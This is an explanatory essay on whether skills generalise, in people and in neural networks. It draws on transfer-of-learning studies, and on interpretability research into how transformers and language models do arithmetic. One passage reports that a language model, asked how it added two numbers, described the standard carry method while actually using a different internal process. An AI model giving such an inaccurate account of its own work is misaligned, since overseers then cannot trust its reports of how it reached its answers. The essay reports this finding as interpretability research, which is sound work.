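They count against Hanson on the main point. Developers trained one large network to predict text, and it became competent at translation, computer code and tenancy law without a separate component for each. In 2021 Alexander wrote that OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and generate pictures because the company had worked out how to direct the same kind of learning ability at each task, not because it had three brilliant teams working on three problems. Developers do add to the network, for example with further rounds of training and tools like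 calculators and search engines, but the central network is far less specialised than Hanson's account would suggest.

Language models also pose a problem for Yudkowsky's reading. He emphasised that AlphaGo Zero did better without human knowledge, but a language model without it would be useless, since practically everything it learns at first comes from text that people wrote. This seems to support Hanson's point that knowledge accumulates through culture, because the models began with what people had spent centuries finding out and writing down.

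Yudkowsky foresaw that Hanson might fall back on the claim that AI systems couldn't quickly absorb the many facts people had gathered over centuries. That claim no longer holds, because language models have absorbed a great many of those facts in months. So it seems that accumulated knowledge was as important as Hanson thought, and that a fairly simple method could absorb it, as Yudkowsky thought. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that AI had generalised faster and earlier than he had argued in the original debate.

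Language models don't show that mastery of one task leads to general ability. Nobody made one by training a Go program for longer. Game playing contributed only what researchers learned from it, such as how to train large networks and reward them for success. The models became broad because their training text covered almost every subject. To predict the next word well, a model has to continue recipes, proofs, lawsuits and love letters, so the task is broader than it sounds. Training, like natural selection, applies a single criterion to a huge variety of problems.

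Of Mitchell's three examples, Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, only GPT-3 is an ancestor of today's chatbots. In 2020 you could reasonably have suspected this from GPT-3's few-shot learning. People had called all three systems "a first step", so the phrase gave no reason to single out GPT-3.

### How much should one success change your mind?

We can apply Bayes' theorem to this dispute, as we did to the exam. Suppose again that a system has a 10% chance of being broadly able, and that a broadly able system would have a 90% chance of succeeding at some impressive task.

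If general systems succeed 90% of the time and narrow systems 60%, a success multiplies the odds that a system is general by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) become 1 to 6 (about 14%).

If narrow systems succeed only 5% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 18, raising them to 2 to 1, or a chance of about 67%.

| Chance of success if broadly able | Chance of success if narrow | Chance of being broadly able, after a success |
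|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | about 14% |
| 90% | 5% | about 67% |

The calculator belongs in the top row, where success is not evidence of general ability. Dreyfus's history of AI supports choosing a high number in the middle column. If one field after another produced early successes and then stalled, early success must be easy to get without a method that leads to general ability. In these terms, his mistake was to treat a weak signal as proof that the method would fail. A success in the second row still raises the probability from 10% to 14%, and no result in the table lowers it below 10%.

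The numbers also depend on whether the question is about the trained network or the method. AlphaGo Zero's network can take in only Go positions, so there is nothing to estimate. For the method, success at Go was decent evidence that it would work on other games, and AlphaZero soon confirmed that it did. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what AlphaGo Zero had done but disagreed about whether simple methods could eventually produce broad systems. Hanson thought simple methods would have some narrow successes like this even if breadth needed much more, which puts him near the top row. Yudkowsky belongs lower down because he thought such a success would have been surprising if Hanson were right.

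Several successes can be stronger evidence of general ability than one, if the tasks are different enough. If a method that leads to general ability has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task, and one that doesn't has a 60% chance, each independent success multiplies the odds that the method leads to general ability by 1.5. Three would multiply them by about 3.4, raising a 10% chance to about 27%. But AlphaZero's successes at Go, chess and shogi weren't independent, because a method that needs exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games could master all three and still be no use for anything else. If success at one game guaranteed success at the others, the first success should have raised the chance to about 14%, and the other two should have left it there.

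## Does practice at one skill make people better at others?

People are the usual standard of general ability. Chollet argued that someone who plays chess superbly must have a general ability to learn, but it doesn't follow that playing chess improves that ability. Teachers long assumed that studying some subjects did improve it. Pupils learned Latin and geometry, which few of them would ever use, because this was supposed to strengthen memory, attention and reasoning for every purpose, as lifting weights strengthens an arm. This doctrine became known as formal discipline.

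### Marking verbs and guessing areas

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested whether practice at one small, measurable skill improves another. They timed people on one task, trained them on a similar task until they had clearly improved, and then timed them on the first task again.

One person spent about 250 minutes practising marking the verbs on printed pages. By the end, his time for the same amount of text had fallen from 617 seconds to 431, and he made half as many errors. When he went back to marking other parts of speech, his time had fallen only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and his errors had risen from 15 to 50. Even that small gain in speed might not have come from the training, because eight people who repeated three of the tests without practising in between were 5%, 9%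 and 14% faster the second time.

In another experiment, people guessed the areas of paper rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved a lot on rectangles of the shape they practised and less on other shapes. Some people were much better at judging one size than another almost the same. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when the area was 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 when it was 42.

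Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that words like "attention" and "observation" don't name single abilities that practice could strengthen. They argued that practice at one task improves another only when the two have "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can estimate a triangle's area by comparing the two, and someone who has noticed that he always guesses areas too low can correct for this with any shape. People got better at marking words containing *e* and *r* after practising with *e* and *s*, but both tasks involve looking for an *e*.

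They called their experiments rough and warned against relying on any single figure. Some of the results came from one person. They also noted that they had tested whether practice at one task makes people better at another, but not whether it helps people *learn* the other task faster. In Chollet's terms, they measured skill but not how efficiently people acquire it.

Critics thought the theory ruled out too much. One, quoted in the National Association of Scholars' *Charles Murray and Progressive Education*, pointed out that no two blows of a hammer are alike, since the nail is deeper in the wood and the sun lower in the sky each time. If every difference blocked transfer, nobody could learn to use a hammer. A defender of the theory can answer that the blows share a grip and a swing. But unless researchers decide which parts count as shared before they see the results, the theory can explain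 any result.

Later evidence favours Thorndike, at least on Latin. A blog post about him by Clark (2012) describes a study by Haag and Stern of two comparable groups of German pupils, one learning Latin and the other English. After two years, the groups didn't differ in verbal or non-verbal IQ, or in their marks for German or mathematics.

### How far is "far"?

Researchers kept disagreeing for another century, partly because they meant different things by far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, identified nine dimensions on which one case of transfer can differ from another. Three of them concern what people transfer:

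- the kind of skill, from a fixed procedure to a general principle;
- the change the researcher measures, such as speed, accuracy or choice of method;
- whether people have to recognise for themselves that the skill applies, or only have to carry it out.

The other six concern how much the two situations differ: the subject matter, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose (such as work or an exam), whether people act alone or with others, and the form of the task (such as speech or writing).

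A pupil who learns percentages in class and uses them in a shop a year later stays within one subject, but the place, time and purpose are very different. Another who uses a method from a physics lesson in the chemistry lesson that follows changes the subject and almost nothing else. It's hard to say which is the further transfer. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers had never tested other important ones. Barnett and Ceci also thought it misguided to look for a single number that measures how much far transfer there is.

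### Chess, music and memory training

Most recent studies test whether training in one activity improves performance on general tests of thinking or in school subjects. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't play. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and is 15 points on most IQ tests.) But this may be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and keep playing. To find out whether chess improves these scores, researchers have to give lessons to some children and not to others.

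Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of many such experiments on children and young adolescents. On average, chess lessons improved cognitive and school test scores by 0.34 standard deviations. That would be worth about 5 IQ points, and would take an average child past roughly 63% of the others. Music lessons improved scores by 0.16 and working-memory training by 0.12. (Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using it.)

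These averages mix two kinds of experiment. In some, the comparison group did nothing special. In others it was an active control group, which did some other new activity, so that both groups had the excitement of something new and a reason to expect improvement. Most of the benefit disappeared when the control group was active:

| Training | Tests | Gain over inactive controls | Gain over active controls |
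|---|---|---|---|
| Music | thinking and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | thinking and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Only one of the chess experiments had an active control group, and its gain was 0.10. Memory training did reliably help with other memory tasks, as the theory of identical elements predicts. In a later analysis of 41 studies, *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that children improved more on memory tests that more closely resembled the training.

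*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) then combined several meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people. It added video games and "exergames", which mix mental and physical exercise, and included adults as well as children. It also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures. The problem is serious in this field because a typical experiment has only about 20 people in each group, while about 175 per group are needed to detect a gain of 0.3 reliably. After these corrections, and counting only studies with active controls, memory training improved performance on memory tasks by 0.19 and on other tasks by 0.01. Across all the programmes, the average far-transfer effect was zero.

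Sala and colleagues call this lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition", which goes further than their evidence. They checked whether the effect differed between programmes or age groups and found no real variation, which answers part of Barnett and Ceci's objection to averages. But they used only tests taken immediately after the training, so they couldn't tell whether it helped people to learn something else later. Thorndike and Woodworth had noticed this gap in 1901.

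Detterman (1993) argued that people rarely transfer what they have learned to new problems. He admitted that the progress of civilisation looks like a long history of applying old principles to new problems. His answer was that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer, which suggests that transfer is difficult.

### Why school might be different

Staying at school longer seems to raise people's scores on intelligence tests. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people. They estimated that an extra year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points.

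Children who stay at school longer may have been cleverer to begin with, so the estimates come from three kinds of study that try to allow for this. The first compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. The second uses changes in the law. Norway, for instance, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), men's scores on their military entrance exam rose by about 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school. The third compares people who had the same early test score but went on to get different amounts of education.

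*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the average gains as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It accepts that the first two estimates rest on strong designs but doubts the third, because test scores depend partly on luck. If two students have the same score at 18 and only one goes to university, the one who goes was probably a little more able than the score suggested, and will tend to do better on a later test even if university has no effect.

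Only the largest of these gains matches the roughly 5 points that chess lessons seemed to add before anyone looked at active controls. The first two school figures are more credible, though, because the cut-off dates and legal changes had little to do with how clever the children were. But there is no placebo for school, so these studies can't rule out that some of the gain comes from practice at sitting tests.

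*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that schooling raises intelligence test scores because it teaches knowledge and strategies that are useful in the tests, and because it probably requires more memory and reasoning than whatever children would otherwise be doing. Those demands can't fully explain why school raises scores when chess lessons don't, because chess and memory training are demanding too. School also lasts much longer than any training programme and covers far more. In an intelligence test, people define words, work with numbers, spot patterns and follow unfamiliar instructions, and over a year pupils practise something like each of these.

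If that's right, schooling fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements quite well. A broad curriculum shares parts with many other tasks, so it can produce a lot of near transfer, which shows up as a higher total score. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* supports the view that education improves a set of specific skills rather than general ability, and Sala and colleagues cite it as support for the theory.

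The question isn't settled. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used the school-entry cut-off to study 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Schooling improved their knowledge, working memory and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. These results suggest that lessons teach more than facts, but the gains could come from learning strategies that work on many kinds of puzzle.

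### Arithmetic at the market stall

Even within arithmetic, skill in one setting may not transfer to another. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children at nearby schools who had never sold goods.

The researchers first went to the stalls posing as customers. One might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and then give 163 rupees in change. The researchers chose unusual quantities so that children couldn't rely on prices they had memorised. Among 201 children in Kolkata, between 95% and 98% got each sale right by their second try, and most of them did the arithmetic in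 their heads.

The same children then took a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers. Almost all the children had attended the grade that teaches subtraction, and most had reached the one that teaches division.

In Delhi, the researchers tested 400 market children and 200 schoolchildren of similar age. The market children were again almost perfect at the stall, but only 15% could do the written division, compared with 56% of the schoolchildren. The schoolchildren also sold plastic goods for plastic money in a pretend market. They answered correctly 51% to 69% of the time, even with pen and paper and no time limit.

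A third study in Delhi made the pretend market more like a real one by setting a time limit and taking away the paper. It also included a word problem that should have been familiar to both groups. A boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market. He buys 450 grams of peas, priced at 100 rupees a kilogram, and 200 grams of tomatoes, priced at 90. What should he have left? (The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so he has 137.)

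| Task in the third study | Market children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| A sale, real or pretend | 85% | 10% |
| Vishal's shopping, first attempt, no paper | 36% | 1% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |

The two groups calculated differently. To multiply 43 by 11, many market children took 43 tens and added another 43. Schoolchildren tended to write everything down, and some turned 24 × 8 into a column of eight 24s or into tally marks. Banerjee told MIT News, in *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*, "They learned an algorithm but didn't understand it."

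Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. Encouraging the market children, or starting with market problems, made them less stressed but no better at subtraction. Paying market children for correct answers made no clear difference, and neither did offering schoolchildren gifts. Telling market children to imagine a bare sum as a purchase did not help either.

The researchers think that market children do badly on school problems because they switch to school methods they have never mastered. Only 4% of the children used pen and paper to price something they sold themselves, but 58% did for sums with no context. When a sale involved new goods, new prices and unfamiliar units, accuracy fell from 96% to 61% and more children used pen and paper. So a child may have a method that works but not use it, because the problem seems to need a different one.

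The study's title is a little too strong. Selling vegetables involves multiplying, adding and subtracting but hardly ever long division, so some of the gap comes from testing children on an operation they rarely practise. In the Delhi studies, the researchers also accepted customary rounding in the market tasks. When they gave market children the same additions and multiplications with and without a concrete setting, the children got 72% right with it and 64% without. Schoolchildren got 73% and 78%. These differences are real but much smaller than the difference between 85% and 10%. The children also weren't randomly assigned to work in markets, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

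All this suggests that "arithmetic" names several skills, much as Thorndike and Woodworth thought "attention" did. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) lists counting, calculation, estimation, remembering number facts and solving word problems among the parts of arithmetic, and reports that a person can be strong in almost any one of them and weak in another.

### From people to machines

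People who argue that a system can probably do one difficult thing because it has learned another may be relying on an analogy with people, which is weaker than it looks. Knowing that someone plays chess is a reason to expect them to reason well, since the average player scores higher than about 69% of non-players. But there's little sign that chess causes this. Able people are more likely to take up the game and become good at it, so their skill is evidence of an ability they already had. A chess program plays chess because its engineers chose the game for it, so its skill doesn't support the same inference.

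Weak transfer also doesn't prove that a system lacks general ability. People can learn to cook, drive and keep accounts, though getting better at one of these helps very little with the others. Their ability is general because they can learn each skill when they need it. So if fine-tuning a language model on chess didn't improve its answers about tenancy law, the result would be much like what happens when people practise a skill. Uneven performance isn't proof either, since a child who can price onions instantly but can't do long division can obviously reason.

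Results about people are a poor guide to how far a machine's skills will generalise. A child who starts chess lessons can already talk, plan and recognise thousands of objects, so a few months of chess can add only a little to those abilities. A neural network may start with no skills, and its training may include more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Training also adjusts numbers that the network uses for other tasks, so learning one skill could affect others more widely than it would in a person, and could make them worse as well as better.

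The theory of identical elements probably applies to machines in some form, but the parts that two tasks share depend on how the learner does them. A child who works at a market and a child taught at school can both multiply 43 by 11 with almost no steps in common. A network may use a third method, with parts that it also uses in tasks that seem unrelated to us. Researchers can also study transfer more directly in language models than in children, by training copies of the same model on different things and comparing them. Psychologists have to rely on active control groups and school-entry dates.

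## Do neural networks learn arithmetic as a rule or as a store of answers?

Researchers can trace how a network that has learned arithmetic reaches its answers, which psychologists can't do with a child. A network that has only stored the sums it trained on will fail on new ones, while one that has found a method may also be able to use it on longer numbers or in tasks that don't look like arithmetic.

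### Adding on a clock face

The clearest results come from addition *modulo* a number, which means adding and then keeping only the remainder after division by that number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15, and 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. The table of such sums is finite, so researchers can train a network on part of it and test it on the rest.

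In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did this with addition, division and other operations, mostly modulo 97. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't see digits and had to learn what the numbers were from how they combined. In their best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the rest until 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking".

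Someone who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded, roughly correctly, that the network was then a lookup table. Such a long delay before generalising isn't typical, and Power and colleagues picked settings that exaggerated it. When they trained on more of the table, the scores on seen and unseen cases tended to rise together. For some operations, the network never got beyond memorising within the training budget. With *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, it still failed on unseen cases even when trained on 95% of the table.

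Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a similar network on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and worked out what it had learned. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock, and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. It works with the cosines and sines of the angles, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

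cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock *w* is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. If the hand has length 1, the cosine is how far its tip is above the centre, and the sine is how far the tip is to the right. For 7 these are −0.866 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.866. The formulas give:

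- height: (−0.866 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.866) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
- distance to the right: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.866 × −0.866) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

A hand whose tip is level with the centre and 1 unit to its right points at 3, which is the answer. The calculation doesn't subtract 12, because a hand that passes the top starts round again.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer. On the clock, 2 and 4 would score 0.87 and 9 would score −1. But with 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that's off by 1 scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. On a circle with steps of 14 places, an answer that's off by 1 scores only 0.71. An answer that's off by 8 still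 scores 0.998 there, but it scores −0.99 on the circle with steps of 35 places.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by interfering with the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five speeds it relied on, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead.

They also found that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The network first memorises its examples, then gradually builds the clock method alongside the memorised answers, so for a long stretch of training it contains both a store of answers and a rule. Finally, weight decay, a part of training that pushes the network's numbers towards zero, removes the memorised answers, and the score on unseen sums rises sharply.

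Networks also find methods other than the clock. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had shown that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same sums. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply modulo a prime number by turning multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. For example, modulo 7, 2 is the same as 3² and 4 is the same as 3⁴, so you can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 3⁶. Both 3⁶, which is 729, and 2 × 4, which is 8, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

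Nanda's network is even narrower than Wei's adder, because it can add only the numbers from 0 to 112.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them solve problems such as 226 − 68. They examined individual neurons, small units in the network whose output rises or falls with the input. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between about 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. None of these neurons can identify the correct answer, 158, on its own, but many of them raise its probability, and together they make it the most likely answer.

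Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall to zero because the other rules still supported the right answer. They call the models' method a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models had neither memorised their sums nor learned a reliable general procedure. When a model got a sum wrong, more neurons were relevant than when it got one right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less.

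Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and found a more orderly structure. The models represent a number as a point on a helix. Its position along a straight line gives the number's rough size, and its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 give the number's remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these circles, much as Nanda's network does. To test this, they replaced a model's internal representation of a number with their own reconstruction from the helix, which preserved most of the information the model needed for the sum. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, so that part remains a hypothesis. On sums of two numbers below 100, the three models scored 77.2%, 80.5% and 98.0%.

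The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a circle that repeats every 2, so one researcher may count it as a crude rule and another as part of a clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports two such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one for odd answers and one for even. Switching off just these two made the model more likely to choose a number next to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circles like these but think the circles are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

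Anthropic researchers traced a sum through the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku and report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) that the model works out 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The model has learned the one-digit addition table, as schoolchildren do, but it doesn't add the columns from right to left and carry.

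When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that didn't teach it to describe its method. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses a general rule.

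All of this work on Claude is limited by its method. Lindsey and colleagues studied a simplified copy of the model and then checked their findings on the original. They say the technique gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they try.

### The same parts in other tasks

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the part that adds 6 and 9 becomes active in other texts. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and one had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. Others were academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and a model can predict this by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

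Feucht and colleagues found something similar when they asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which it could have counted round. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, for ordinary sums and for questions about months, days of the week and hours. Switching off these neurons cut the model's accuracy at plain addition from 95% to 24%. When they were the only neurons left on in that layer, accuracy was still 86%.

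The researchers then copied the model's intermediate result for 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the intermediate result from the August question into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but it usually computes 10 + 20 = 30 correctly and then fails to turn 30 into a month. The AI company Goodfire, in *a geometric calculator*, calls the shared neurons an "addition module".

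This is the best evidence so far that a skill as narrow as adding 6 and 9 can be reused for other tasks inside a learning system. Nobody programmed the model to use the same neurons for sums and months. The finding also gives Thorndike and Woodworth's "identical elements" a literal meaning, since researchers can point to the elements that two tasks share. A pocket calculator's adding circuit can help with an academic reference only if somebody types in the sum.

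But all these tasks involve addition, even though their subjects differ. The results don't show that the adding neurons help with tenancy law. They also don't show that practice on sums alone would have been enough, because the training text also contained dates, tables and references. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model must first work out that the text calls for addition and which numbers to add, and they don't know how it does that.

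Even within arithmetic, much of what a model learns isn't shared between tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. And although Llama can usually say which month comes six months after August, Feucht and colleagues found that it couldn't do the same arithmetic when they asked for a remainder after division by 12. The market children in Kolkata and Delhi similarly struggled with sums out of context.

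### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) list many earlier reports of language models doing badly at arithmetic in *AI-rithmetic*, including one by Dziri and colleagues from 2023. Multiplication was especially hard. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama both failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers.

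Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit multiplication to find out why. The last digit of the answer is easy, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The thousands digit is much harder. Four pairs of digits contribute to it directly and six more affect it through carries, so the network has to combine ten of the sixteen possible products. After ordinary training, the networks got the first digit and the last few right but never learned the ones in the middle. They answered fewer than 1% of the problems correctly, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. (Another group had reached 95% with a model of two billion parameters, so size may help eventually.)

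The same small design reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues began training with examples that included all the written working, then removed a little of it at a time until the network saw only the question and the answer. The trained network computes products of single digits early on, stores them, and retrieves them when it needs them for a later digit. Another network succeeded without seeing any written working because the researchers also trained it to predict a running total.

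So the first networks could represent a method for multiplication, but ordinary training didn't lead them to it. This suggests that a system's failure at a simple task isn't a reliable sign of what such systems can't do, and that training may not find a general method even when one exists.

Other models learn the steps of long multiplication but get the final addition wrong. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small network that split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 and 80 × 3. It calculated these correctly, including the zeros, but got the total wrong when it had to add them all in one step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example from a much larger model, Qwen3-8B. Asked for 62 × 79, it correctly wrote 558 and 4,340 but added them to make 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement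 learning, it got the total right.

Models still do arithmetic much better when they write down the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but that even the leading ones can't multiply five-digit numbers this way. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 10 × 10 = 100, and above this level accuracy often falls almost to zero.

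### Longer numbers than in training

Wei, whose adding network learned from 16-digit numbers and then added million-digit ones, has also trained a network to multiply. The network in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) has only 321 adjustable values and learned from binary numbers of two to six digits. It made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits.

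Wei disagrees with Bai and colleagues, who say multiplication is hard because it requires combining digits that are far apart. Wei argues that this need comes from writing the numbers in a line. If you write the products of all the pairs of digits in a grid, as in long multiplication at school, each later step involves only neighbouring squares. Transformers and other designs that used the same grid learned to do a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on a grid larger than the ones in training.

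As with addition, Wei had chosen a design that makes the general rule easy to learn, so this is only weak evidence that the network discovered multiplication. Wei's program also filled in the grid of products before the network started, and the training examples showed the correct next step from many different half-finished grids. The network only had to learn to move the products into place and carry. In Chollet's terms, much of the skill came from knowledge Wei had built in.

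Large language models make a different kind of error on long numbers. Bie and colleagues asked several leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. All became less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Depending on the model, 56% to 92% of the mistakes were of two kinds. Either the model lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one had slipped a few places sideways, or it made a carrying mistake in a column that added to exactly 9 or 10.

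The carrying errors looked like independent slips. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of 1%, it gets a sum with 20 borderline columns right about 82% of the time, but a sum with 200 only about 13% of the time. So a model can have learned something close to the carry rule and still fail on long numbers because it doesn't apply the rule reliably enough.

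Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems that involved adding numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits or multiplying numbers of 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments and groups of digits), which left plenty of room for working.

| Model | Correct answers out of 220 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
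| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five models with public weights | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 23 at best |

The top three got every multiplication right, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, had already found in June 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 of its multiplication questions correctly, including one that multiplied two nine-digit numbers. Long multiplication is therefore no longer a good example of a task language models can't do.

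These scores still don't prove that the models have an exact rule. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones, and no number of correct answers guarantees the next. Mohsenvand shows how to get a guarantee with a much smaller model. His system, Sketchpad, writes the problem on a grid and shows the model only three squares at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and an ordinary program writes these down and moves to the next three squares. There are only 2,446 possible views, so Mohsenvand could test every one. He also proved that a model that gets them all right will solve every problem correctly at any length, provided the surrounding program works properly.

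The proof depends on the model receiving no other input. If it also received its earlier steps, as a chatbot does when it writes out its reasoning, the number of possible inputs would be unlimited. A model could then pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model inside Sketchpad, solved 23 of the 220 problems by itself and all 220 with the grid and some extra training. It had learned a store of 2,446 small facts, and the rest of the rule was mostly a way of applying them repeatedly, as with the carry rule that children learn. This is why it's often hard to say whether a network has learned a rule or a store of answers. In Sketchpad, a conventional program does much of the work of applying the facts, so the system is closer to a calculator than to a chatbot.

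### What changes when a model calls a calculator

*Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* suggested that a machine which learned arithmetic late, after other skills, might do it in a slow and convoluted way, as people do. Adding 6 months to August with circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 fits that description quite well. Some readers replied that it wouldn't matter, because anyone could attach a calculator to the machine, and many language models can now send a sum to a calculator or write a short program to do it. Another reader pointed out that people can use calculators too.

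A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the rest of the problem to the model. Mohsenvand proves that if a system splits a calculation into several steps and the final answer is wrong, it calculated at least one step wrongly, sent the wrong numbers to a step, or combined the results wrongly. A reliable calculator rules out only the first of these errors. If Ana has 27 stamps and buys 35 more, the model still has to send the calculator 27 + 35, not 35 − 27, and then report the answer.

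The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a few lines of Python code to add the two numbers, and it did much better than the version that couldn't. Bie and colleagues still found errors, which happened when the model didn't use code or miscopied the result.

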